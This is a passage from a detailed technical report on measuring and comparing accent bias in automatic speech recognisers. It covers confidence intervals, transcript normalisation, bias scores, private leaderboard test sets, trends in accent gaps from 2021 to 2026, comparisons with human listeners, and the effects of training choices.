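If the program draws from the 200 sentences, the interval runs from about 10% to 14%, assuming that each speaker's errors fall at random across their sentences. If it draws from the four speakers and takes all the sentences of each, the interval runs from 5% to 22.5%. Of the 256 equally likely ways to draw four speakers, 81 leave out Dung and give a WER of 10% or less, while 67 include her at least twice and give a WER of 16% or more.

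Drawing speakers is the right way to estimate how the recogniser will do on other Vietnamese speakers. Errors cluster by speaker, because all of Dung's sentences share her voice, speaking rate and microphone. If all four speakers read ten times as many sentences, the interval based on sentences would shrink to about a third of its width, but the interval based on speakers would barely change.

With only four speakers, even a range of 5–22.5% is probably too narrow. The usual formula for small samples, based on the t distribution, gives 0–29%. Forty speakers who varied as much as these four would narrow the range to about 8.5–15.5%. The thirteen men from Bradford and Leicester showed that such variation is realistic.

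To calculate an interval for the gap between two accents, the program should draw speakers separately from each group and subtract one group's error rate from the other's each time. Comparing two recognisers on the same people requires less data. Suppose a second recogniser has error rates of 3%, 5%, 8% and 24% on An, Binh, Chi and Dung. Its average is two points lower than the first recogniser's, and its error rate is lower for every speaker. If the program draws each person's two results together, the interval for the improvement is 1 to 3.25 points, even though the separate intervals for the two recognisers overlap almost completely.

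Husain and colleagues used a paired bootstrap of this kind, with 10,000 draws, on their recordings of English learners. They found that choosing training recordings rich in names raised the share of names their recogniser reproduced by 2.8 to 4.2 percentage points, with p < 0.0001 in all three regions. But they do not say whether they drew speakers or utterances. If they drew utterances and some learners supplied many of them, the p-value makes the result look more certain than it is.

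### Text normalisation

Scores also depend on how the scoring program cleans up the texts before comparing them. Suppose the reference transcript is "Um, the colour printer is in room twenty." and the recogniser writes "The color printer is in room 20". The table shows the effect of applying the main steps of the Open ASR Leaderboard's normalisation one after another.

| Step | Remaining errors | WER |
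|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | "Um," missing; "The", "color", "20" | 4/8 = 50% |
| Remove capitals and punctuation | "um" missing; "color", "20" | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| Delete fillers | "color", "20" | 2/7 = 29% |
| Standardise spelling | "20" | 1/7 = 14% |
| Standardise numbers | none | 0/7 = 0% |

Some of these steps change the accent gap as well as the overall error rate. The leaderboard's normaliser converts British spellings to American ones. Without that step, a recogniser that always wrote "color" would make extra errors against British, Australian and Indian transcripts but not against American ones, and the difference would look like an effect of accent.

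The normaliser deletes fillers but not repetitions. The leaderboard's transcripts of AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, keep disfluencies, but its LibriSpeech transcripts do not. A recogniser that leaves out repetitions can therefore lose accuracy on AMI but not on LibriSpeech.

Normalisation can also hide real errors. The Qatar Computing Research Institute publishes the rules it uses for Arabic and English in its *ASR Leaderboard*. One rule turns every form of the letter alef into a plain alef. Arabic writers often omit the sign that distinguishes the forms, so the rule prevents many false errors. But it also makes أن ("that") and إن ("if") identical, so confusing the two is not counted as an error. For English, the rules keep an apostrophe inside a word, which keeps "we're" and "were" distinct.

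Two error rates are therefore comparable only if they were scored by the same rules. Hume AI adopted the Open ASR Leaderboard's normaliser and its way of pooling words, so it presents its figures as directly comparable with the leaderboard's. The scoring rules match, but the recordings differ, so a higher WER in one ranking may only mean that its recordings are harder.

### Where measures of bias disagree

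Some researchers also calculate a bias score, which combines the gaps between several groups into one figure. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared several such scores on Dutch. They trained a recogniser on about 430 hours of speech by native adults, then trained it again with augmentation (adding faster and slower copies of the recordings and altering their frequency patterns). They also tested a small version of Whisper before and after further training on the same speech.

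The test speakers were native Dutch-speaking children, teenagers and older adults, and non-native teenagers and adults. One bias score averages the WER gap between each group and the group with the lowest WER. Another averages the gap between each group and a "norm" group of native adults. The WERs in the table are for people talking to a machine, except the norm group's, which are for telephone conversations.

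| | Without augmentation | With augmentation | Whisper small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm group, native adults | 23.7% | 19.9% | 54.1% |
| Native children | 48.7% | 38.4% | 54.5% |
| Native teenagers | 38.6% | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Native older adults | 40.9% | 37.2% | 50.9% |
| Non-native teenagers | 58.2% | 50.5% | 59.3% |
| Non-native adults | 59.4% | 54.4% | 73.1% |
| Average gap to the best group, in points | 13.2 | 18.7 | 18.9 |
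| Average gap to the norm group, in points | 25.5 | 21.5 | 1.6 |

Augmentation lowered the error rate of every group, but whether it reduced bias depends on which of the two scores is used. The average gap to the best group grew by more than five points, because native teenagers, already the best group, improved by 12.2 points and non-native adults by only 5. The average gap to the norm group shrank by four points, because the norm group improved less than most other groups. When Patel and colleagues divided the gap to the norm group by the norm group's error rate, the result stayed at 1.08.

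Whisper was almost unbiased by the average gap to the norm group, at 1.6 points, although its word error rate for non-native adults was nearly 75%, 19 points above the norm group's. Error rates were 13.5 points below the norm group's for native teenagers and 3.2 points below for older adults, so the positive and negative gaps nearly cancelled. The norm group's own error rate was also very high, perhaps because telephone conversations are harder to transcribe than speech to a machine. A worst-group score avoids the cancellation and ranks Whisper last, at 73.1%, and the recogniser with augmentation first, at 54.4%.

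A bias score can also rise when recognition improves only for native speakers. On read speech, further training cut Whisper's error rate for the norm group from 17.1% to 7.8%, while the average for the other five groups fell only from 42.4% to 42.0%. The average gap to the norm group therefore grew from 25.3 to 34.2 points. The paper gives the second gap as 24.9, which would mean bias fell slightly, but this must be a mistake, because it doesn't match the error rates or the relative score in the same paper.

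Patel and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on average error rates and favour reporting the standard deviation as well, because it captures variation both between and within groups. The augmented recogniser had a lower average error rate but a larger standard deviation across the groups (11.2 points against 9.6). However, a standard deviation does not show which group is doing badly. Patel and colleagues also publish every group's error rate, so readers can calculate whichever score they prefer and see when two scores conflict.

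### What an accent benchmark should control

If recordings differ in more than accent, no scoring formula can isolate the effect of accent. In 2022, Aksënova and colleagues at Google listed recording quality, background noise, conversational style and content as factors that affect accuracy and must be dealt with explicitly. Noise and recording quality can vary by region, and regions differ in who lives there, so a benchmark that ignores these factors may measure speakers' surroundings as well as their accents.

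They also want representative data for every group, and they say a benchmark should consider factors such as the number of people affected, the severity of the errors and the recogniser's speed. Vocabulary and grammar need attention too, because a regional variety may use word sequences to which the recogniser's internal language model assigns a low probability.

For accents without transcribed recordings, researchers can add noise to a recording or shift its frequencies, then check how much the recogniser's output changes. If the output changes more for one accent than for another, the recogniser is probably less accurate on the first. This method saves the cost of transcription, but it cannot replace a reference transcript, because a recogniser that writes "sheep" for "ship" every time would look perfectly stable.

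### Private test sets on the Open ASR Leaderboard

Public test recordings can leak into training data, and developers can look for training data that resembles a well-known test. Hugging Face, which hosts the Open ASR Leaderboard, added private recordings in May 2026 to make both harder. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes 11 private sets from the data companies Appen (seven) and DataoceanAI (four). Developers submit their recogniser, and Hugging Face runs it on them.

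| Accent | Read sets | Conversational sets | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 2 | 3 | 16.0 |
| British | 1 | 1 | 8.4 |
| Indian | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Canadian | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Australian | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |

The leaderboard shows separate averages for the American and non-American sets, and for read and conversational speech. Hugging Face withholds the scores for individual sets so that developers cannot tune their systems to one accent or one supplier. As a result, an Indian user cannot find out how well a recogniser does on Indian English, even though Hugging Face has measured it.

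The non-American average covers six sets, four of them British, Canadian or Australian and two Indian, so it does not specifically measure non-native accents. Most people in Britain, Canada and Australia grow up speaking English, and many Indians also speak it from childhood. If a recogniser's error rate on Indian English rose by six points and nothing else changed, the average would rise by two. The recogniser could fail badly on speakers from Korea, Vietnam or Brazil without changing the average.

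The two averages also differ in speaking style, which Aksënova and colleagues said a benchmark should control. Three of the five American sets are conversational, but only two of the six non-American sets are. If every set counts equally, a recogniser with a WER of 5% on all read speech and 15% on all conversation, whatever the accent, would average 11% on the American sets and 8.3% on the others. It would appear to do better on non-American accents even though accent made no difference. The published gap between the two averages therefore probably understates the effect of accent. Comparing only read sets, or only conversational ones, would avoid this problem, but it requires scores that Hugging Face withholds.

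Appen says it deliberately balanced men and women almost equally in its sets because gender and accent gaps in benchmarks have hidden real differences in performance. Hugging Face lists the hours in each set but not the number of speakers. Each Indian set, for example, is a little over an hour long and could contain five speakers or fifty. Without speaker counts, outsiders cannot judge how wide the confidence intervals should be.

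Both suppliers also sell speech data for training recognisers. Wei Chu, a researcher at Olewave, pointed this out in a comment on the announcement and urged extra caution about mixing the private sets into the rankings. Chu added that many good open collections don't get this attention because their creators have no sales staff to promote them. The announcement's author agreed that caution was needed and replied that the default average excludes the private sets for that reason. Users must switch them on to see how the ranking changes. Researchers can propose open collections through the project's public code repository.

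Hugging Face had also asked both suppliers not to give the test recordings to clients. It acknowledges that similar recordings from the same supplier could still help a recogniser, but argues that using two suppliers balances out the advantage of buying from one. This works less well when a large developer buys from both. Keeping the private sets out of the default average is a stronger safeguard, but it also leaves the leaderboard's headline ranking entirely dependent on public recordings.

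On 6 November 2026, the maintainers announced the addition of speakers from Egypt and Nigeria (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). Most Egyptians who speak English learned it as a second language, so the Egyptian recordings come closer to testing non-native speech than any of the 11 earlier sets. Nigerian speakers of English include people who have spoken it since infancy, like Tolu, and people who learned it at school, and a single Nigerian score would not separate the two groups.

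### Names, fillers and exact values

Word error rate gives names the same weight as other words, so Husain and colleagues also measured entity recall, the share of names in the reference transcript that the recogniser reproduced exactly, ignoring capitals. They measured filler recall the same way, because a tutor needs to know how often a learner says "um". The table gives their results for Indian learners.

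| Recogniser | WER | Names reproduced | Fillers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.1% | 76.6% | 91.3% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 7.2% | 78.6% | 25.4% |
| Whisper | 9.6% | 78.6% | 1.6% |
| Parakeet | 13.0% | 53.6% | 0.4% |

Whisper made about a third more word errors than Universal-3 Pro but reproduced the same share of names. Part of the difference in WER may come from Whisper leaving out fillers that the reference transcripts kept. The WERs of those two systems would be little help to someone choosing a recogniser to take down customers' names, but a language tutor would have a clear reason to prefer Qwen3-Omni.

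Entity recall does not penalise a recogniser for inserting names that nobody said, and an exact match counts a reasonable alternative spelling as a failure. The score also depends on who or what wrote the names in the reference. Husain and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write them because professional annotators had made mistakes with local foods, bands and other things they did not know. Gemini may make different mistakes, and a recogniser that spells names the same way would have an advantage.

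A test can allow for variation in spelling by checking whether the right value can be recovered from the transcript. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes 300 recordings of workplace speech that contain 1,482 values such as phone numbers, file paths and dates. A language model judges each value and accepts one spelled out in words if it is unambiguous. Whisper large-v3 and a recent version of Parakeet both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of the values and Parakeet 78.8%, a difference of about 126 values. The leaderboard has reported this score beside WER since 2 December 2026. The test does not compare accents, but the same scoring would work on accented recordings.

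### Judgements about the speaker

Some newer systems take in speech directly and answer it, advise the speaker or grade a performance. A low error rate does not show that such a system treats speakers equally. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2 November 2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI rated speakers in interviews and tests. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script. A correct transcript would be the same for every speaker, so a benchmark has to compare the ratings to detect this kind of bias.

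*VIBE* (2026) tests whether such differences depend on the choice of recordings. It measures how much several audio models' answers vary with the speaker's accent, first on the Speech Accent Archive and then on L2-ARCTIC. The models ranked in a similar order on both collections (Spearman's ρ = 0.76, where 1 means the same order). On L2-ARCTIC, accent affected the models' advice most, with an average bias score of 8.25, and their reviews of job candidates least, at 1.97. The similar rankings are reassuring because L2-ARCTIC has only 24 speakers, but they do not make the estimate of bias for any one accent precise.

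As with transcripts, the scoring method affects the result when speech models are scored on their answers. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares how helpfully three speech models answer people with different accents, using a language model as the judge. When the judge chose between answers to two accents, answers to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. When it picked the best and worst answers from larger groups, no accent differed reliably from mainstream American English (all p > 0.37). The judge found the answers equally respectful in 88% of the paired comparisons, so a test of politeness alone would not have detected the difference in helpfulness.

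## How large the accent gap is and whether it is closing

Recognisers make far fewer errors than they did twenty years ago. Harrington and colleagues put the best word error rates (WER) of 2005 at around 20–30%, and in November 2026 they gave the best average on the Open ASR Leaderboard as about 4.4%. The test recordings have changed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Recognition has improved for second-language speakers too, but studies disagree about whether the accent gap is closing, partly because they calculate the gap differently.

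### Absolute and relative gaps

The absolute gap is the difference between two groups' error rates, in percentage points. The relative gap divides that difference by the comparison group's error rate. For second-language (L2) and native (L1) speakers,

absolute gap = WER(L2) − WER(L1)

relative gap = [WER(L2) − WER(L1)] / WER(L1)

If a recogniser gets 4% of native speakers' words wrong and 12% of learners' words, the absolute gap is 8 percentage points and the relative gap is 200%. If a new version halves both error rates, the absolute gap falls to 4 points but the relative gap stays at 200%.

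In *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Roll and Graham (2025) tested ten models on seven collections of English speech and concluded that the relative gap widens as models get larger and better at native speech. The gap was 243.6% for Whisper tiny, the smallest version of Whisper, and 504.0% for Whisper medium.

The fairest comparison in the data comes from the Speech Accent Archive, where native and non-native speakers read the same "Stella" paragraph. The table gives the error rates published in August 2025 and the gaps calculated from them.

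| Model | Native WER | Non-native WER | Absolute gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Whisper base | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Whisper small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Whisper medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Whisper large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Whisper large, tuned | 0.8% | 3.7% | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Canary-180M-Flash | 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.8 | 3.2 |
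| Canary-1B-Flash | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Canary-1B | 0.8% | 4.0% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Phi-4 | 1.1% | 5.0% | 3.9 | 3.5 |

From Whisper tiny to Whisper large, the gap between non-native and native error rates shrinks from 8.3 to 3.3 percentage points, but it grows from 2.3 to 3.7 times the native error rate. This is because the non-native error rate falls by more points (7.7 against 2.7), while the native rate falls by a larger proportion (75% against 65%). Rounding in the published figures is too small to explain the rise in the relative gap from tiny to large, though it could explain the differences in that gap among the three best versions of Whisper.

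Some of the pattern comes from how the relative gap is calculated. It is divided by the native error rate, so when that rate is near 1%, a small change in it has a large effect on the relative gap. Canary-1B and Canary-1B-Flash both got 4.0% of non-native speakers' words wrong, yet their relative gaps are 4.0 and 0.7. Canary-1B-Flash looks much fairer only because it did worse on native speakers. Reports of either kind of gap should therefore include both error rates.

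The absolute gap is more useful than the relative gap to someone deciding whether to dictate their email. At the archive's error rates, a non-native speaker using Whisper tiny would have to correct about 36 words in a 300-word message, 25 more than a native speaker. With Whisper large, they would have to correct about 13, or 10 more than a native speaker. The larger model would save them a lot of time, even though the relative gap has grown.

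The relative gap shows how unequally the remaining errors are split between native and non-native speakers. If both groups dictated the same number of words, non-native speakers' transcripts would contain 77% of Whisper tiny's errors and 82% of Whisper large's. This imbalance can hurt non-native speakers when other people compare their transcripts with those of native speakers. For example, a manager used to nearly clean text may blame the remaining mistakes on the speaker.

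Neither measure gives the chance that a whole voice command is transcribed correctly. If word errors were independent, Whisper tiny would transcribe a ten-word sentence perfectly 69% of the time for native speakers and 28% for non-native speakers. For Whisper large, the figures would be 91% and 65%. Real errors cluster, so the true percentages would be higher, but a non-native speaker would still have to repeat many more commands than a native speaker.

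### When native and non-native speakers do different things

Roll and Graham's headline figures combine several speech collections. Averaging the published error rates within each group gives relative gaps of about 245% for Whisper tiny and 495% for Whisper medium, close to the paper's figures. For Whisper, the native average covers two collections of read speech, the Speech Accent Archive and CMU ARCTIC. The non-native average covers the Speech Accent Archive, a private Cambridge collection of learners' formal speaking assessments, and recordings from Speak & Improve, an online practice platform for learners.

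No native speakers did the Cambridge or Speak & Improve tasks. Whisper large had error rates of 13.9% and 12.8% on those recordings, compared with 4.2% on non-native speakers in the archive. The gap between its native and non-native error rates is about 8.5 percentage points when calculated from the averages and 3.3 points on the archive alone. The other 5 points could come from the tasks, the microphones or the learners' command of English as well as from their accents.

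The choice of collections can reverse the trend. On the archive, the relative gap rises from 3.2 for Canary-180M-Flash to 4.0 for the larger Canary-1B. Averaged over all the collections, it falls from about 4.3 to 3.0, mostly because the error rate on the Cambridge recordings drops from 38.8% to 15.9%. Roll and Graham did not run Whisper on Common Voice, L2-ARCTIC or ALLSSTAR, so Whisper's average gap is not comparable with those of Canary and Phi-4.

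A second comparison uses CMU ARCTIC and L2-ARCTIC, in which speakers read the same sentences. The three Canary models had error rates of 2.3–2.9% on CMU ARCTIC and 6.8–8.9% on L2-ARCTIC, with relative gaps of 2.0 to 2.1. Their relative gaps did not grow with model size or with accuracy on native speech. Phi-4 had a larger relative gap of 3.6. These gaps are approximate because Roll and Graham count CMU ARCTIC as native but describe it as containing some non-native speakers.

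On Common Voice, most of the models did almost equally well on native and non-native speakers. Roll and Graham suggest that crowdsourced recordings vary so much in other ways that the usual difference is hidden. The contributors may also have milder accents than learners in an exam, since they volunteered to read English aloud and labelled their own speech. If so, the small gap is real for those people but does not apply to most learners.

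The study is good evidence that recognisers work less well for non-native speakers and that scale alone does not remove the gap. Its "scaling law of disparity" fits Whisper's results on the archive well, but it is weaker as a general law because it depends on which collections are averaged. The study also mostly compares models of different sizes, so it gives little evidence about whether the gap is closing over time.

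### Speakers of tonal languages

Roll and Graham also grouped speakers by how their first language uses pitch and stress. In August 2025 they reported that Canary-1B had an average error rate of about 10% for speakers of tonal languages, such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, and about 5.5% for speakers of stress-accent languages, such as Spanish. The first rate is about 1.8 times the second, although they describe it as more than double. The other Canary models showed the same pattern.

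The chart behind these averages gives counts of 21 for tonal languages, 79 for stress-accent languages and 5 for native English. Roll and Graham describe these as counts of speakers, but they are probably counts of varieties, since the Speech Accent Archive alone has far more than five native English speakers. An average over 21 varieties could depend heavily on a few of them.

Roll and Graham suggest that tonal speakers carry over patterns of pitch and rhythm that recognisers handle badly. They may be right, but tonal languages also tend to differ from English in their consonants and vowels. In Choe and colleagues' study, the group with extra errors on consonant clusters included Mandarin and Vietnamese speakers, along with speakers of Japanese and Korean, which are not tonal. The tonal group would still have a higher error rate if dropped consonants, rather than pitch and rhythm, caused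 the whole difference.

Many stress-accent languages are European and share vocabulary with English, and their speakers may have had more practice in English. A fairer test would be to replace the pitch in recordings of Vietnamese speakers with that of native English speakers reading the same sentences, leaving the vowels and consonants unchanged. If this reduced the error rate much more than the same processing did with the original pitch, pitch would be part of the cause.

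### Sixteen recognisers, 2021 to 2025

Metzger and colleagues tested whether the gap has narrowed. In October 2026 they reported results for 16 systems, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech (October 2021) to Meta's Omnilingual (November 2025). They chose eight sets of recordings, from four collections, that the systems' developers had not used as benchmarks.

In each of the eight sets, the gap is the difference in error rate between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average error rate across the 16 systems. The standard was mainstream American English in seven sets and southern British English in the eighth. Averaged over the systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish speakers in OpenSLR-83, a collection of British and Irish regional speech, to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince* in ALLSSTAR.

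They then calculated the rank correlation between each system's release date and its gap. A correlation of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before, and 0 would mean no trend. The decline was statistically significant in only two of the eight sets, OpenSLR-83 (ρ = −0.75) and the read sentences of L2-ARCTIC (ρ = −0.60). OpenSLR-83 contains regional accents of people who grew up speaking English, so only the L2-ARCTIC sentences give significant evidence that the gap is shrinking for second-language speakers.

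Even there, the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR-83, the gap widened again with each of the last three releases, and Omnilingual's gap matched the four-year average of 9.2 points.

The gaps in the other six sets may also have narrowed, even though none showed a significant decline. With 16 systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a slow or uneven improvement.

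Metzger and colleagues also measured setbacks by averaging the increase in error rate across every pair of systems in which the later one had a higher error rate on an accent. If three successive systems had error rates of 10%, 14% and 12%, the increases would be 4 points (first to second) and 2 points (first to third), and the average setback would be 3 points. The table gives their results for 2021–2025.

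| Recordings | Worst-served accent | Average setback for that accent, in points | Average setback for the standard accent, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, read sentences | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-ARCTIC, picture stories | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR-83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
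| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing-test sentences, first list | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing-test sentences, second list | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The worst-served accent had larger setbacks in all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in all but OpenSLR-83 and the Speech Accent Archive. Metzger and colleagues found that the first version of Whisper did unusually badly on Americans in the archive, whereas Roll and Graham measured an error rate of only 0.9% for Whisper large on the archive's native speakers. Metzger and colleagues had cut the recordings into pieces of about six seconds, which may partly explain why the two results differ.

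The largest setbacks involve MMS, a system that Meta released in May 2023 to cover more than 1,000 languages. Its error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was higher than that of a December 2022 version of Whisper by 65 points on one list of sentences and 45 points on the other. MMS transcribed a Korean speaker's "please call Stella, ask her to bring these things" as "please costella escr to bring these things".

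The systems in the comparison had different aims. Meta built MMS to cover more languages, not to improve on Whisper's English. OWSM was an attempt to reproduce Whisper with public data, and Qwen-Audio performs many tasks besides transcription. Listing them by release date shows what developers were producing in those years, not that any user's recogniser got worse. Someone free to choose could have stayed with Whisper, but a call-centre customer or job applicant has to use whatever system the company picked.

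The setbacks also partly reflect the existing gap between accents. If a weaker system doubled everybody's errors, an accent with a 15% error rate would have a setback of 15 percentage points, and one with a 5% error rate would have a setback of 5. Comparing percentage increases would show whether recognisers are less stable on minority accents or just consistently worse on them.

Tracking the worst-recognised accent keeps failures visible, but chance inflates the result, as it does any worst-group score. This approach also measures the gap for only one of ALLSSTAR's 22 accents, so the gap may have closed for some speakers of the other 21 without affecting the result. The gap on the L2-ARCTIC picture stories is especially uncertain because its American baseline is a single recording.

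Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test their systems. The systems' technical reports describe 61 evaluations on English benchmarks, but only 12 used a benchmark concerned with a variety of accents. Four of the ten model families had no evaluations of this kind. Developers who check every new system on American English will notice if it gets worse there, but they can miss a setback for Vietnamese speakers. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test whether systems evaluated on more accents had smaller setbacks. NVIDIA tested Canary-Qwen, released in July 2025, on three accent benchmarks. Its error rate on one list of sentences read by Nkore speakers was still 6.7 points higher than that of Whisper's first version, from September 2022.

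A clearer test of progress would compare successive versions of the same product, or the best system available each year, on the same recordings. It would report results for every accent and identify the worst.

### Recognisers available in 2026

The broadest results for 2026 come from Ayllon and colleagues, who tested 40 recognisers and reported gaps of about 2 to 8 points in July. For the ten best recognisers, English from countries where it is widely used as a second language, such as India and Nigeria, was roughly 1.5 to 2 times as hard as native English. That implies a relative gap of 0.5 to 1, much smaller than the 3.7 for Whisper large on the Speech Accent Archive.

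The two tests differ too much to show that the relative gap fell so far in a year. The 2026 test used clips from online videos, and even the best recognisers' error rates for native speakers on these clips were several times Whisper large's rate on the archive. A higher native error rate lowers the relative gap even if the absolute gap stays the same. The tests also group speakers differently.

Beck and colleagues' role-played calls, also from 2026, give similar results. On these calls, Parakeet has a 3.7-point gap between Indian and American callers, which is a relative gap of 0.6. GigaSpeechBench, released in June 2026, has no matching American recordings, so it can't be used to calculate a gap.

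In November 2026, Dahal and Dahal wrote that gains on native benchmarks do not transfer reliably to accented speech, although their test had no native comparison group. Coverage of Nepali accents is also limited. L2-ARCTIC has no Nepali speakers, and the speakers labelled as Nepali-accented in Svarah come from India.

Low error rates on public benchmarks may also exaggerate progress. Ayllon and colleagues tested 11 recognisers from the Open ASR Leaderboard on VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches in the European Parliament. They checked whether the recognisers reproduced mistakes in the reference transcripts, and whether they wrote names and numbers that had been silenced in the recordings. Most of the 11 showed signs of having adapted to a benchmark in at least one of the tests. These signs largely disappeared when a generic synthetic voice read the correct text. Like leaked test recordings,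 such adaptation can distort the measured accent gap if it affects only one of the two groups.

### Comparison with human listeners

Some recordings are hard for anyone to transcribe. If people make as many errors as a recogniser on the same recordings, the errors may come from unclear speech or poor sound. If people make far fewer, at least the recogniser's extra errors are avoidable.

*Deep Speech 2* (2015), which describes a recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, made this comparison on read English from VoxForge, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The test used 1,024 recordings from each of four accent groups. The "European" group came from countries where English is not a first language, and the "Commonwealth" group included British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand speakers.

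| Accent group | Deep Speech, previous version | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Canadian | 15.01% | 7.55% | 4.85% |
| Commonwealth | 28.46% | 13.56% | 8.15% |
| European | 31.20% | 17.55% | 12.76% |
| Indian | 45.35% | 22.44% | 22.15% |

Human listeners made fewer errors than Deep Speech 2 in every group, but they also had an accent gap. The recogniser's error rate was 10.0 points higher for European speakers than for North American speakers, while the listeners' was 7.9 points higher. For Indian speakers, the listeners' gap (17.3 points) was larger than the recogniser's (14.9 points). On these recordings, then, only about 2 points of the European gap and none of the Indian gap were specific to the recogniser.

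However, human performance is not a fixed limit. Listeners used to Indian English would probably have made fewer errors, and a recogniser can train on more of it than most people ever hear. Poor recordings or reading mistakes may also have raised the error rates of both people and machines.

The table also shows an early case where the absolute gap shrank but the relative gap barely changed. Between the two versions of Deep Speech, the gap between Indian and North American speakers halved, from 30.3 to 14.9 points, but remained about 2.0 times the North American error rate.

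Recognisers have since caught up with people on some second-language speech. In *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, Kim, Chernyak and colleagues (2024) tested four recognisers on learners' speech mixed with noise. Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially in loud noise. *Recognition of Second-Language (L2) Speech by Human and Machine Listeners* (Bradlow, 2024), an abstract for an October talk, also reports that a leading recogniser could match or exceed human accuracy.

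A recogniser can match human listeners and still have an accent gap. Bradlow notes that both people and recognisers usually make more errors on second-language speech, particularly in noise. Whisper could therefore transcribe a learner's sentence more accurately than the average listener and still do much better on a native speaker's. Its errors also differ from people's, so some may involve words that a listener would have found easy.

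*Large-scale assessment of speech intelligibility*, by Kim, Goldrick and Bradlow, describes a database that could show how much of recognisers' current accent gap also occurs in human listeners. It covers 114 second-language speakers and 25 native speakers from the ALLSSTAR corpus, each reading 120 short sentences from a hearing test. Ten Americans who grew up speaking English transcribed each speaker's sentences. Average accuracy per speaker ranged from 43.7% to 92.7% for second-language speakers and from 69.9% to 94.8% for native speakers, so listeners understood some second-language speakers better than some native ones.

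Those averages can't be compared with recognisers' error rates on clean recordings, because the researchers added noise to seven-eighths of the sentences, leaving only 15 per speaker without it. Those 15 come from the same hearing test as the sentences on which Metzger and colleagues found large setbacks for Nkore speakers, so researchers could score people and recognisers on identical recordings.

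The comparison would slightly favour the human listeners. They heard the noisy sentences first, so they had 105 sentences to get used to each speaker before the clean ones. A recogniser normally processes each recording separately. Giving it some of the speaker's earlier sentences as context would make the test fairer.

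## Which training changes reduce accent errors

A recogniser may fail on an accent because it was trained on too few similar voices, or because it never learned to distinguish the sounds the speaker uses. Changing the training helps to test both explanations. If adding recordings of more people reduces errors, the recogniser lacked examples. If the same recordings reduce errors further once the network has learned the speaker's own sound categories, it also lacked those categories. A fair test also measures the error rate for native speakers, to show whether the change makes recognition worse for them.

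### More speakers, more hours or more accents

A team that can afford five hours of transcribed speech can record one person for five hours or fifteen people for twenty minutes each. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) compared such choices in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*. They took a version of MMS already trained on speech in many languages, trained it to transcribe, and tested it on accents missing from the transcribed speech.

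In one study, training on more speakers reduced errors on unfamiliar accents, even with the same amount of training speech. The English recognisers were trained on Americans reading audiobooks and tested on the learners in L2-ARCTIC. With five hours of training speech, going from one speaker to fifteen cut the character error rate (CER) from 19.8% to 15.6%. Adding speakers also reduced errors on unfamiliar regional accents of Spanish and Mandarin. With two and a half hours of Mandarin, going from five speakers to fifteen cut the CER from 60.3% to 39.9%.

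When the researchers trained a recogniser on speech from one American and increased the amount to 40 hours, the CER for other Americans kept falling, but the CER for learners stayed near 20%. A recogniser apparently needs training speech from many people to learn which differences between voices don't change a word.

Yong and colleagues also varied the accents in the training data while keeping 20 speakers at an hour each. They replaced up to four of the Americans with speakers from Ireland, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The learners' error rate fell at first and then rose again, so the researchers advise teams with little data to look for more speakers before more accents. This advice is sensible for teams choosing among native accents, such as American and Irish. But each added accent had only one speaker, and all of them were native English speakers, so the experiment does not show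 whether training on Korean learners would reduce errors for Vietnamese learners.

### Fine-tuning on learners' speech

Developers often fine-tune a finished recogniser, which means training it further on the speech they care about. Sun, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR*, fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on 28 hours of learners' speech from Speak & Improve. Examiners had graded the learners from A2 (elementary) to C1 (advanced) on the Common European Framework of Reference, a standard scale of language ability. Before fine-tuning, Whisper got nearly 17% of the A2 speakers' words wrong and under 8% of the C1 speakers'.

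Plain fine-tuning lowered the average word error rate (WER) from 10.2% to 9.2% but raised the A2 speakers' rate by about a fifth. The extra errors were mostly inserted words. On a separate development set, the fine-tuned recogniser inserted 295 words into A2 speech, and 224 of them were "and". Learners often say "and" while they plan the next phrase, so the recogniser probably learned to write it wherever a speaker hesitated.

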